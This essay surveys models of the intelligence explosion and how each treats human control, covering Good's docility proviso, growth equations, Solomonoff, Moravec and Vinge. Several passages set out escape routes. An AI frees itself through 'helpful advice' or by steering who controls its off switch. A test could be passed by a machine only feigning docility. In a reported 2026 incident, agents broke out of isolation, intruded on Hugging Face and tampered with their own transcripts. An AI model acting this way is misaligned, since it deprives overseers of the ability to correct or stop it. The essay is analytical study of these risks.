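# Human control in models of the intelligence explosion

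## What these models describe, and what control means in them

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that occurs when AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. Since then, computer scientists, philosophers and economists have modelled it with verbal arguments, differential equations and month-by-month scenarios. Most of this work concerns whether the feedback would accelerate or run down, and how far it could go. The models vary widely in how they treat human control, meaning whether anyone could still direct, correct or stop the machines during the process.

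Recursive self-improvement is the feedback process in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, which then do the same. It need not end in an explosion, since the gains might shrink with every round. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an explosion as progress in which years of advances happen in months or less. Their co-authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. They report that AI systems at Anthropic carried out 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision by August 2026, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. They judge that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion,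 but that the gap is narrowing.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company uses an AI system to improve its training method, the procedure that turns data and computing power into a finished model. The system proposes changes, runs small experiments and finds a combination that yields an equally good model with 20 per cent less computation. The company then uses the new method to train a second system on the same chips. Because the new method uses computation more efficiently, the second system is more capable than the first, including at improving training methods. It finds the next saving sooner, or finds a larger one, and the company uses that saving to train a third system.

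Chan and colleagues divide the mechanism into two parts. Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce produces still better systems, which enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system in research almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists other such loops, in which AI designs better chips, adjusts its own trained parameters, or rewrites the surrounding software through which it works.

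*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can do, so it does not require a lone program editing its own code. For the more autonomous versions, the paper says authors should specify how much humans do and where. In the example above, people might choose the research problem, read the experimental results, approve the new recipe, or start the training run. A company could automate all but the last of these steps, or none of them, and either arrangement might count as recursive self-improvement.

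Definitions differ in how much human involvement they allow. Ord's is deliberately wide and covers cases where humans still do almost all of the work. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, restrict self-improvement to loops that run without continuous human supervision. In these loops, the model gathers its own training data, selects from it, updates itself and refines its answers, while automated evaluation steers the cycle. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a definition of "intelligence explosion" under which the process, past a certain point, "no longer requires human intervention". The interviewees used "takeoff", "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way.

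So two people can both call an explosion likely and mean different things about the role humans play in it. Even the narrower definitions leave open whether people can stop a process that no longer requires them, as they usually can with a factory that runs unattended at night.

### The growth equation

To turn the loop into a forecast, modellers commonly write an equation for how the pace of improvement depends on the capability that AI has already reached. In its simplest form it is

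dA/dt = kA^p

A is the capability of AI systems on some numerical scale, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p measures the strength of the feedback, meaning how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that Chan and colleagues use for a different quantity, so p avoids a clash.)

When A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 0.5 and 4 if p is 2. But the next doubling also requires twice the gain, since going from 2 to 4 adds twice as much as going from 1 to 2. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last if p is below 1, the same time if p is 1, and less time if p is above 1. The table shows the doubling times for four values of p, with k set in each case so that the first doubling takes 12 months.

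| p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | Growth continues, but slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | Faster than exponential; all further doublings fall within 41 months of the start |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | Faster than exponential; all further doublings fall within 24 months of the start |

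In the last two rows, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the equation gives an infinite A at the end of it. This is a mathematical singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. On the usual reading, the equation may fit well for a time, possibly over an enormous range of capability, until some limit it omits becomes important. The equation also treats progress as continuous, although it happens in steps. Each step lasts one generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its improved successor.

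Chan and colleagues work through an example by averaging estimates from research in three subfields of AI. They assume that AI does all the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short, and arrive at an exponent, p, of 1.39. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at four and a half months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after roughly a year and a half. The estimates are loose, and for two of the three subfields the range of uncertainty includes values of p below 1, at which progress would slow down.

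A is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale that players use for ratings. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Progress in chess therefore gives p = 0 on the first scale and p = 1 on the second. Some modellers avoid the problem by letting A stand for efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. Efficiency is easier to measure, but Ord points out that the resulting model describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence.

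No term in the equation stands for a person, whatever A measures. If a company required its researchers to approve every new training recipe, the approval would appear only as a delay that slows growth. A committee that studied each proposal would have the same effect on the curve as one that signed without reading, if both took equally long and let the same proposals through.

### Control, oversight, alignment and corrigibility

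Control is the ability of humans to direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever the system's goals are. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Many writers are less definite. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that even long discussions of the subject often don't explain what control is or what exactly people would lose.

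One source of confusion about control is oversight, which means checking an AI system's actions closely enough to catch and correct errors. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which compares published definitions, finds that some are based on control and others on oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of the evidence on AI risk, included oversight in its definition of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves it out and defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. It helps to distinguish the two, because a supervisor may notice a fault but have no means of fixing it, or may be able to shut the system down but never notice the fault.

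Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intend. The 2026 safety report gives an example of a mismatch, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its behaviour had looked perfect in training because going to that spot also got the coin, so the mismatch showed only after the coin was moved.

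Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to help its overseers correct it. The help matters because a machine that is merely indifferent to its off switch has no reason to keep the switch working, and might disable it by accident while doing another job. Control is something people have over a machine, and they can get it from the machine's corrigibility, from locks and switches that work regardless of its disposition, or from both.

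Three cases show how these properties come apart.

A first example is a system that runs a country's electricity grid exactly as its operators intended, but is so entangled with the grid that nobody can switch it off or change its instructions. It is aligned, but out of control by the definition above. Chin and colleagues would hesitate to call it out of control, because they define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which people may have without directly controlling the AI. A household with steady electricity, for example, is getting what it wants. But their definition also requires that people can reset their goals. If the operators later decide to favour hospitals over factories and the system carries on as before, they have lost control under both definitions. An aligned system that nobody can stop is therefore safe only as long as its aims keep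 up with what people want, and nobody can correct it if they don't.

Existing products have shown the opposite case, a misaligned system that people still control. The 2026 safety report describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose them. Nobody had intended such messages, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its developer could still modify it or take it offline. The report therefore separates such faults from loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. People can remedy misalignment in a system they can stop, provided that somebody notices it in time.

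That proviso fails in the third case, a system that people watch without understanding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety tests, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. A company in this position could have complete logs, a dashboard and a working off switch, and still have no good basis for deciding when to use the switch. Control can be lost this way without any system resisting people. The 2025 safety report calls the end state "passive" loss of control, in which systems make decisions too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee meaningfully.

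Control also comes in degrees. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were each supposed to take a cybersecurity test in isolation. Instead, they coordinated over an improvised message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. Chan and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that AI systems can get past containment. They associate a graver outcome with more capable systems, which might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to shut down. A company may pass through many intermediate degrees of control between full command and that outcome as its systems improve.

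### Four ways to treat control in a model

An author who models an intelligence explosion has to put control somewhere, if only by leaving it out. There are broadly four options.

An argument can include control as a condition. Its conclusion might be, for example, that superhuman machines would bring great benefits provided that their makers can still switch them off. The conclusion applies only if the makers can do this, which someone has to show separately.

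Control can instead be a property, such as good goals or a corrigible disposition, that designers build into the first system and rely on each successor to inherit. If each handover independently had a 99 per cent chance of preserving that property, it would survive fifty handovers about 60 per cent of the time. Humans may do little after the start, and control depends almost entirely on goal stability, meaning that a system's goals survive its own modifications and pass to its successors.

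Many models leave out human control. A growth equation can predict when capability will have risen a thousandfold, but it has no term for human instructions. There may be good reasons for this omission. Ord lists meaningful human control among the restrictions that laws or company policies might place on recursive self-improvement, then sets risks and responses aside to study the dynamics.

Finally, control can be a variable in the model that changes as the AI system improves. For example, a modeller might track the share of the system's errors that human reviewers catch, let that share fall as the system becomes more capable, and have the company halt training when it drops below a threshold. This is the most demanding option because the modeller needs numbers for how quickly reviewers fall behind and how people respond.

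In the bottom row of the table, where p = 2, capability doubles ten times in just under 24 months, to about a thousand times its starting level. The curve is the same whether the company's staff can still halt the process in month 20 or lose that ability in month 6. A claim about who directs the result therefore needs a further premise, such as that human reviewers keep pace, or that the first system's goals persist through all its successors. Two authors who agree on every number can disagree about that premise and reach opposite conclusions about human control.

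The premise also affects the forecast of speed. If people can stop the process, the curve holds only as long as they let it run. A modeller who extends the curve to month 24 therefore assumes that people either cannot or will not intervene.

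## Good's argument of 1965 and its condition of docility

This literature began with an argument made as an aside in a long paper about the brain, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, thought that the first machine to outthink people would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits. He therefore spent most of the paper on how groups of neurons might store and recall meaning. The paper discusses the intelligence explosion in one paragraph near the start, and mentions control only in the last clause of one sentence in that paragraph.

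### The argument step by step

Put as a list, the paragraph runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
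5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps 1 and 2 make the machine a better designer than any human. Showing that it could design something better than itself takes another short argument. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that human designers can manage. A better designer could presumably design a superior one. The argument's weak point is that Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, while large teams build computers. A machine might outperform every engineer individually and still do worse than a thousand of them working together, although its owners could run a thousand copies of it.

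Step 4 needs more support than Good gave it. An explosion requires repeated improvements, and the gains might shrink with every round. In a passage reprinted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good grants that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical to build, but thinks it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. This supports the step from human level to the first ultraintelligent machine, but it doesn't show that each machine could design the next as easily. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had considered a possible ceiling on machine intelligence and called its absence only "odds on", a much weaker claim than the "unquestionably" of 1965.

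Step 5 depends heavily on the word "need". If machines do all the inventing, people can stop, but they can stop safely only if the machines keep inventing things that people want. This is why Good's proviso about docility appears here and not earlier. Steps 1 to 4 hold equally for a hostile machine and a docile one. In Good's argument, control is therefore a condition of the good outcome, but it does not affect whether the explosion happens or how fast it goes.

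### Survival and early construction

The paper's first sentence has no proviso: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, connects the claim with the Cold War. On his account, Good saw people facing problems such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and believed that only better thinking could save them. Good had also seen early computing machines help defeat Germany.

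Good expects ultraintelligent machines to create social problems, but he thinks they might also be able to solve them, along with the problems that microbes and men have created. He expects people to fear and respect the machines and "perhaps even" love them. He accepts that these remarks might look fanciful but insists that they seem "very real and urgent" to him. He considers it more likely than not that somebody will build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

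If survival depends on having the machine early, as the opening claim says, delay is dangerous. But the proviso can be a reason to wait, because a machine that isn't docile may be no help and making one docile could take time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine built now has an 80 per cent chance of being docile, that another year of work would raise the chance to 85 per cent, and that an undocile machine is fatal. If other dangers carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe over that year, waiting raises the overall chance of survival from 80 to about 84 per cent. If they carry a 10 per cent risk, waiting lowers it to about 77 per cent. The break-even point is a risk of roughly 6 per cent. Someone who accepts both of Good's claims has to make a comparison like this before concluding that early construction is best.

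### What the proviso requires

The docility Good requires is a disposition of the machine, similar to what later writers call corrigibility. It is therefore different from the control that it is supposed to give people.

In Good's argument, people build the machine without knowing how to control it, ask it for a method, and then use the method it gives them. The machine has to be docile when they ask, which is before they have the method, so the method can't be what made it docile. If "docile" means "under control", the argument is circular, because people can control the machine provided that they already control it.

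Good's wording allows a more charitable reading. "Keep it under control" suggests that the machine is still under control when people ask it how to keep it that way, and "docile enough" requires only enough cooperation for an honest and useful answer. On this reading, modest cooperation at the start leads to lasting control, much as a firm can have an honest bookkeeper design the checks that would catch a dishonest one. The makers could also ask early, before they let the machine design anything. Good made his conclusion depend on the machine's docility but did not promise that the first machine would be docile enough.

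Good seems to have liked this kind of solution. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, quotes a 1982 paper in which he asks how anyone could design an ethical machine when philosophers have failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years. He answers that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" is to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it. Current plans for automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on keeping their successors aligned, follow much the same approach.

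The more charitable reading removes the circularity, but it still doesn't explain why the first machine would be docile. Good's fullest remarks on training come from 1962, when he compared it to bringing up a baby. Trainers would first use demonstration with positive and negative reinforcement, then talking with reinforcement. Reinforcement acts on behaviour, and a machine whose goal is to serve its trainers will behave like one whose goal is to get the rewards, as long as serving earns them. Similarly, the agent in the coin experiment looked perfect until researchers moved the coin. Inspecting the circuits might not have shown which goal the machine had either, because Good expected his theory of the brain to explain the first machine's behaviour only "partly".

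In Good's sentence, "it" refers to the first ultraintelligent machine, but an explosion consists mostly of later ones. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A method of controlling the first machine might be useless on a successor built on unknown principles, and people would then control only the least capable machine in the series.

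To cover the whole series of machines, the argument needs an extra premise, for example that every docile machine will make its successor docile or supply a method of controlling it. The reasoning then becomes a mathematical induction, in which Good's proviso covers the first machine and the extra premise covers the step from each machine to the next. There is some reason to accept the extra premise, since the first machine would understand a successor it had designed and would be closer to it in ability than people are. But like its own makers, the first machine would be trying to control something more intelligent than itself.

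People then have to judge the machine's advice. Some advice is easy to check even when nobody could have thought of it, such as a mathematical proof in which every step is elementary. Advice on controlling an ultraintelligent machine is unlikely to all be easy to check, because it will include claims about how the machine would behave in situations that haven't yet arisen. People can test the proposed method, but a machine only pretending to be docile could behave well during the tests.

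Good was a lifelong Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in, and his method can be used to calculate how much such tests should raise the makers' confidence. Suppose the makers are 80 per cent confident that their machine is docile, and that a docile machine's proposal would pass their tests 95 per cent of the time. If an undocile machine could get a harmful proposal through only 10 per cent of the time, a pass should raise their confidence to about 97 per cent. If the undocile machine could also pass 95 per cent of the time, their confidence should stay at 80 per cent, however thorough the tests seemed. A pass is evidence of docility only to the extent that the two pass rates differ, and that difference is likely to shrink as the machine gets better at anticipating its examiners. Even a perfectly docile machine may also be mistaken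 about how to control itself.

### Good's other proposals, 1959 to 1970

Good made several statements about control, including the clause about docility, and they don't all agree. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described machines designing better machines in an "explosion", after which people would no longer need to work. He named two possible results, Utopia and "the extermination of the human race", and thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Under this plan, the designers supply the aim, and nobody needs to ask the machine for advice on control. In the terms used earlier, the plan builds the right property into the first system and depends on successors inheriting that aim.

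In his 1962 chapter, which is looser and funnier, Good proposes teaching a machine how it is built and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Science would then develop explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Machines with the proper motivation could give political and economic advice, which people would need because of the unemployment and overpopulation the machines had caused. People would give orders to low-grade robots, whose "brains" would probably sit inside the main machines. This would give people less control than it first appears to, because whatever controlled the main machines would also control the robots.

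Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, because the better one would replace it. The 1965 paper mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design its superior. Good treated this reluctance as an obstacle to progress and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. From the standpoint of control, though, the reluctance restrains the explosion. Good's solution removes that restraint and leaves a more capable machine that is still selfish, while his 1965 argument would need it to be docile.

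Good thought that the United Nations should eventually control a single machine, because several of these "futuristic oracles" might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide" to join into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government and added "Oracles of the world unite!" The joke makes it hard to know how seriously he meant the plan. Taken literally, the plan specifies who should control the machine but not how, and it leaves the decision to merge to the machines.

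By 1970 Good was more cautious. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. There would be less reason to hurry if the first machine were certain to explain how to control it, so the proposal suggests that he didn't think people could simply wait for the proviso to solve the problem.

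### The off switch and the slow operator

In a 1951 paper that lukeprog quotes, Good's old colleague Turing wrote that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, *Can digital computers think?*, Turing (1951) mentioned that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A switch seems to avoid the circularity in Good's proviso, since people can cut the power without the machine's cooperation.

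Good took up the suggestion in 1970 and rejected it. He argued that the machine could recommend who should operate it, advising that the operators be paid well and choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. At first the machine only gives advice. Nobody has to break into the power supply, because access to the switch gradually passes to people who won't use it. Good concluded that everyone should watch the machines' motivation, "if possible, just as we should with politicians".

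This story raises a problem for the proviso. An adviser that people trust on staffing or on methods of control can use its recommendations to free itself. So the switch doesn't remove the need for docility unless people can keep the machine's advice out of decisions about the switch.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was pessimistic about human control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He did not suppose that machines would resist control, and he accepted that people might in principle come to understand anything their machines did. But he argued that a machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and that criticism that comes afterwards is too late to prevent harm, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall.

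Wiener pointed out that stopping a machine takes information as well as power. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but can't stand up because no signals reach him about the position of his body. An operator with a working switch but no timely information may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". In his industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output runs as programmed, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener already had a real case of a machine getting beyond its maker in a small way, a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

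By his argument, Good's proviso also requires the machine's advice to describe a method that people can carry out at human speed or one that works without them. Good guessed that computer components would run about a million times as fast as neurons. If thinking sped up in proportion, which is a large assumption, a ten-minute committee meeting would last about 19 years for the machine. A docile machine could wait for the committee, but the committee couldn't force a machine that wasn't docile to wait.

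Wiener also doubted that anyone could have a servant of the sort Good described. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated his duller Roman master. The comparison is suggestive, but it proves less than Wiener wanted, because a Greek slave had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, and intelligence helped him pursue them. A machine might have no such interests unless its makers or its training gave it some. The comparison applies better to dependence, since a master who can't follow his servant's reasoning has little choice but to accept the conclusions, even if the servant is loyal.

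Wiener advised people to be "quite sure", when a machine is too fast for them to interrupt, that the purpose put into it is the one they really desire. Good had asked in 1959 for machines with the aim of serving human beings, and Wiener's tales of magic show what can go wrong with such an aim. In one, a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death.

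### "Extinction" for "survival"

Late in life, Good changed his mind about whether an intelligence explosion would end well. The evidence comes from Barrat, who went to Virginia after Good's death in 2009 to talk to people who had known him. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society had given Good an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his longtime assistant, gave Barrat a copy.

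In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War and says he "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thinks that international competition makes people unable to prevent the machines from taking over, and he calls people lemmings.

Barrat's account is a single source, though he quotes the document directly and explains how he got it. The biography's remark that man will probably construct the deus ex machina "in his own image" fits the published record, since it also ends the opening paragraph of the 1965 paper. In 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor, reissued that paragraph in a technical report with the word "survival" unchanged. Reprints normally keep the original wording, so this is weak evidence that Good had not changed his mind.

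Barrat calls the change a U-turn, which is true of the opening sentence. But Good had written of extermination in 1959 and of dangers and safeguards in 1970, so the fear was old. His newer reason for it was competition. The proviso concerns one machine and the people who question it, but when several groups compete, each may lose by stopping to ask. Even if the first machine were docile and gave excellent advice, a government that feared a rival might not take the time to follow it, and the rival's machine might not be docile. In 1962 Good had imagined the American and Russian machines settling their differences by merging, but in 1998 he no longer seems to have counted on such an outcome.

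### The shortened quotation

Many people know Good's argument without the proviso. Barrat observes that writers often quote the paragraph but almost always leave out the paper's opening sentence, and frequently omit the second half of the sentence about the last invention. A web collection, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, ends that sentence at "need ever make" without marking the omission. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the safety of such machines, also stops before the proviso, as do Ord and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer in their 2026 papers.

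Others quote the whole sentence, including *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* also quotes the rest of the paragraph. After the proviso, Good calls it curious that people so seldom make "this point" outside science fiction, which he thinks is sometimes worth taking seriously. By "this point" he may have meant the explosion, the need for control or both, but readers of the shortened version can't see that ambiguity.

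Good wrote that people can stop inventing if the machine is docile enough, but the cut removes that condition. It also removes the paragraph's only mention of control, so a reader who first encounters Good through the shortened quotation may take him for a simple optimist.

Good himself did not always state the condition of docility. In a forecast from the same paper, he writes that people will need to invent nothing further after an ultraintelligent machine, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". Here he presents the explosion as sufficient on its own, whether or not the machine is docile. Presumably he was abbreviating an argument he had already given in full. Later writers may be doing the same, so the omission is poor evidence of what they think about control. MIRI's researchers have written at length about making such machines safe, and Ord is open about setting the risks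 aside.

The missing clause doesn't affect steps 1 to 4 of Good's argument, which are all a writer needs to study how quickly machines could improve one another. But a writer who also claims that people could leave all further invention to the machines is relying on step 5, and has to explain why the machines would be docile.

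## The first equations, and Vinge's case against confinement, 1985 to 2003

Good wrote no equation for his explosion, but twenty years later Solomonoff (1985) supplied two in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ray Solomonoff had trained as a physicist and worked on how machines might learn general rules from examples. He wanted to know what would happen once machines with roughly human problem-solving ability joined the computer scientists who were making computing cheaper.

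### Solomonoff's two equations

Ord retells the idea as a toy model in which AI systems do all the research that keeps computing speeds doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers run on the faster computers, so they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months. The times form the series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which adds up to four years. This is the growth equation with p = 2.

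Solomonoff's own version begins with human researchers and includes the cost of the machines. In it, c is the size of the computer science community, including people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys, with both variables starting at 1.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows at the rate that spending, R, can add machines to it. In the second, doubling the size of the community doubles the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff set the constant A so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Once the machines match the human community, c is 2 and x doubles every two years. Each dollar then buys more machine researchers, who bring the price down even faster.

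If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, and he calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving the equations exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) His own forecast used the middle case, because he guessed that the computing power of ten thousand human brains would cost $100 million by about 2025 and assumed that people would spend $10 million a year. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

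The second equation is weaker, because a constant A means the twentieth doubling takes no more work than the first. Ord points out that chipmakers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep up the pace. In an afterthought, however, Solomonoff suggested that progress could be faster, because he suspected that a machine with many times one scientist's capacity would be more productive than that many separate scientists. Its parts could share everything they knew, while human colleagues can share only what they can tell each other.

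### Where people come into the model

People and machines of equal ability count the same in c, and neither equation has a term for giving them instructions. R is the only quantity people set, and cutting spending by 99 per cent, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, postpones the infinity by only about 17 years. Spending nothing from the start prevents it, and computing then keeps getting cheaper at the old human pace.

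A later halt achieves less. If people stop buying machines when the community has reached ten times its original size, the first equation keeps c at 10, since the model has no way to switch a machine off, and the second keeps x doubling about every five months. Solomonoff also doesn't ask who would be setting R by then, and the equations would be the same if the machines managed the budget.

When he discusses social effects, he treats control mostly as a problem of people keeping up with new technology. He lists inventions from the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs and lasers, and asks readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. He thinks people handled nuclear energy badly even though they had many years to think about it. He proposes that the machines explain each new technology in terms people can understand. If they can't, he writes, "man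 would be foolish indeed to use it in any way".

That rule would give people a real veto, but it would also change the equations, because the technology in the model is computing. If people refused to use chips they couldn't understand, x would stop rising once the designs became too strange, and the explosion would stop. Even if people could understand every design, a fixed period of study in each round would keep the rounds from shrinking towards zero. Solomonoff thought a person might need years to understand any one of the inventions on his list, so the rule is hard to reconcile with the 11-year forecast.

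Solomonoff also expects the machines to predict the results of social policies, but publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose two forecasts would each come true if published, one in which many people are hurt and one in which nobody is. Solomonoff suggests giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for the choice or letting a human intermediary make it. Whoever chooses has considerable power, because the choice determines what happens. But the intermediary can choose only among the forecasts that the machine reports, so he depends on its honesty, much as the makers of Good's machine did when they asked it for a method of control. Solomonoff worries that people will ask loaded questions or make poor use of good answers, but he doesn't consider that the machine might be dishonest.

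### Moravec and the shrinking human share

The roboticist Moravec (1999) later simplified the model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. With human researchers alone, knowledge grows at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1, and speed grows exponentially, which is a form of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. When computers join the research, the equation becomes dW/dt = 1 + V. The 1 is humanity's contribution, which stays constant while V rises to infinity in a finite time.

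The human share of the research is therefore 1/(1 + V). The table combines Moravec's equation with Solomonoff's four-year doubling for unaided humans. Its last column shows how much later the singularity would come if every human researcher stopped working at that moment.

| Human share of research | Time left until the singularity | Delay if all humans stop work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years | 21 months |
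| 10% | 7 months | 12 days |
| 1% | 3 weeks | under 3 hours |

Well before the process ends, people thus lose the power to slow it by withdrawing their labour. They may still be able to stop it, as the owners of an unattended factory can. Moravec's model has no term for that power, and he doesn't discuss who would direct the computers.

He thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. Under weaker assumptions, he still found a singularity when speed grew as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew in proportion to knowledge. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, considered the cases in between and found that any growth exponent p above 1 produces a singularity, though perhaps a distant one. If growth starts at a rate that would double capability every four years, the singularity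 comes after about six years for p = 2 and after nearly 600 for p = 1.01.

According to Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. Kurzweil preferred an equation with a logarithm, which gives extremely fast growth that never becomes infinite. The disagreement was about the shape of the curve. Sandberg sorts the published uses of "technological singularity" into nine meanings. None of them depends on whether people could still direct the machines, though one allows for artificial intelligence succeeding humanity.

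### Vinge's prisoner

Moravec named his equations after a paper by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge wrote the paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), for a NASA symposium, and it contains no equations. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and the human era to end shortly afterwards. He called the change a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

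Vinge quotes Good's sentence with its proviso but thinks Good failed to pursue the most disturbing consequences. He writes that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He then turns to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who argued in 1986 that people could use superhuman machines safely by physically confining them or building rules into them.

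Vinge argues against confinement by asking readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He has "little doubt" that the prisoner could, over some years of the prisoner's own time, devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. The masters couldn't examine the advice nearly as carefully as the prisoner composed it.

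Thinking faster gives the prisoner more time to plan, but he still has to wait for facts from outside. If he asks his masters a question and they answer an hour later, he has waited 114 years. Unless he already knows a great deal about people, he will learn only slowly which plan would work on his masters. Vinge accepts that speed has limits. He doubts that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight even after living a thousand years as a dog.

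The masters also control when the machine runs. They could pause it after every answer and study the answer for a month, during which the machine would not think. This is a good reply to Vinge, but it would limit the machine to the pace of its readers. Even if confinement worked, the kind of competition that worried Good in 1998 might therefore lead people to abandon it.

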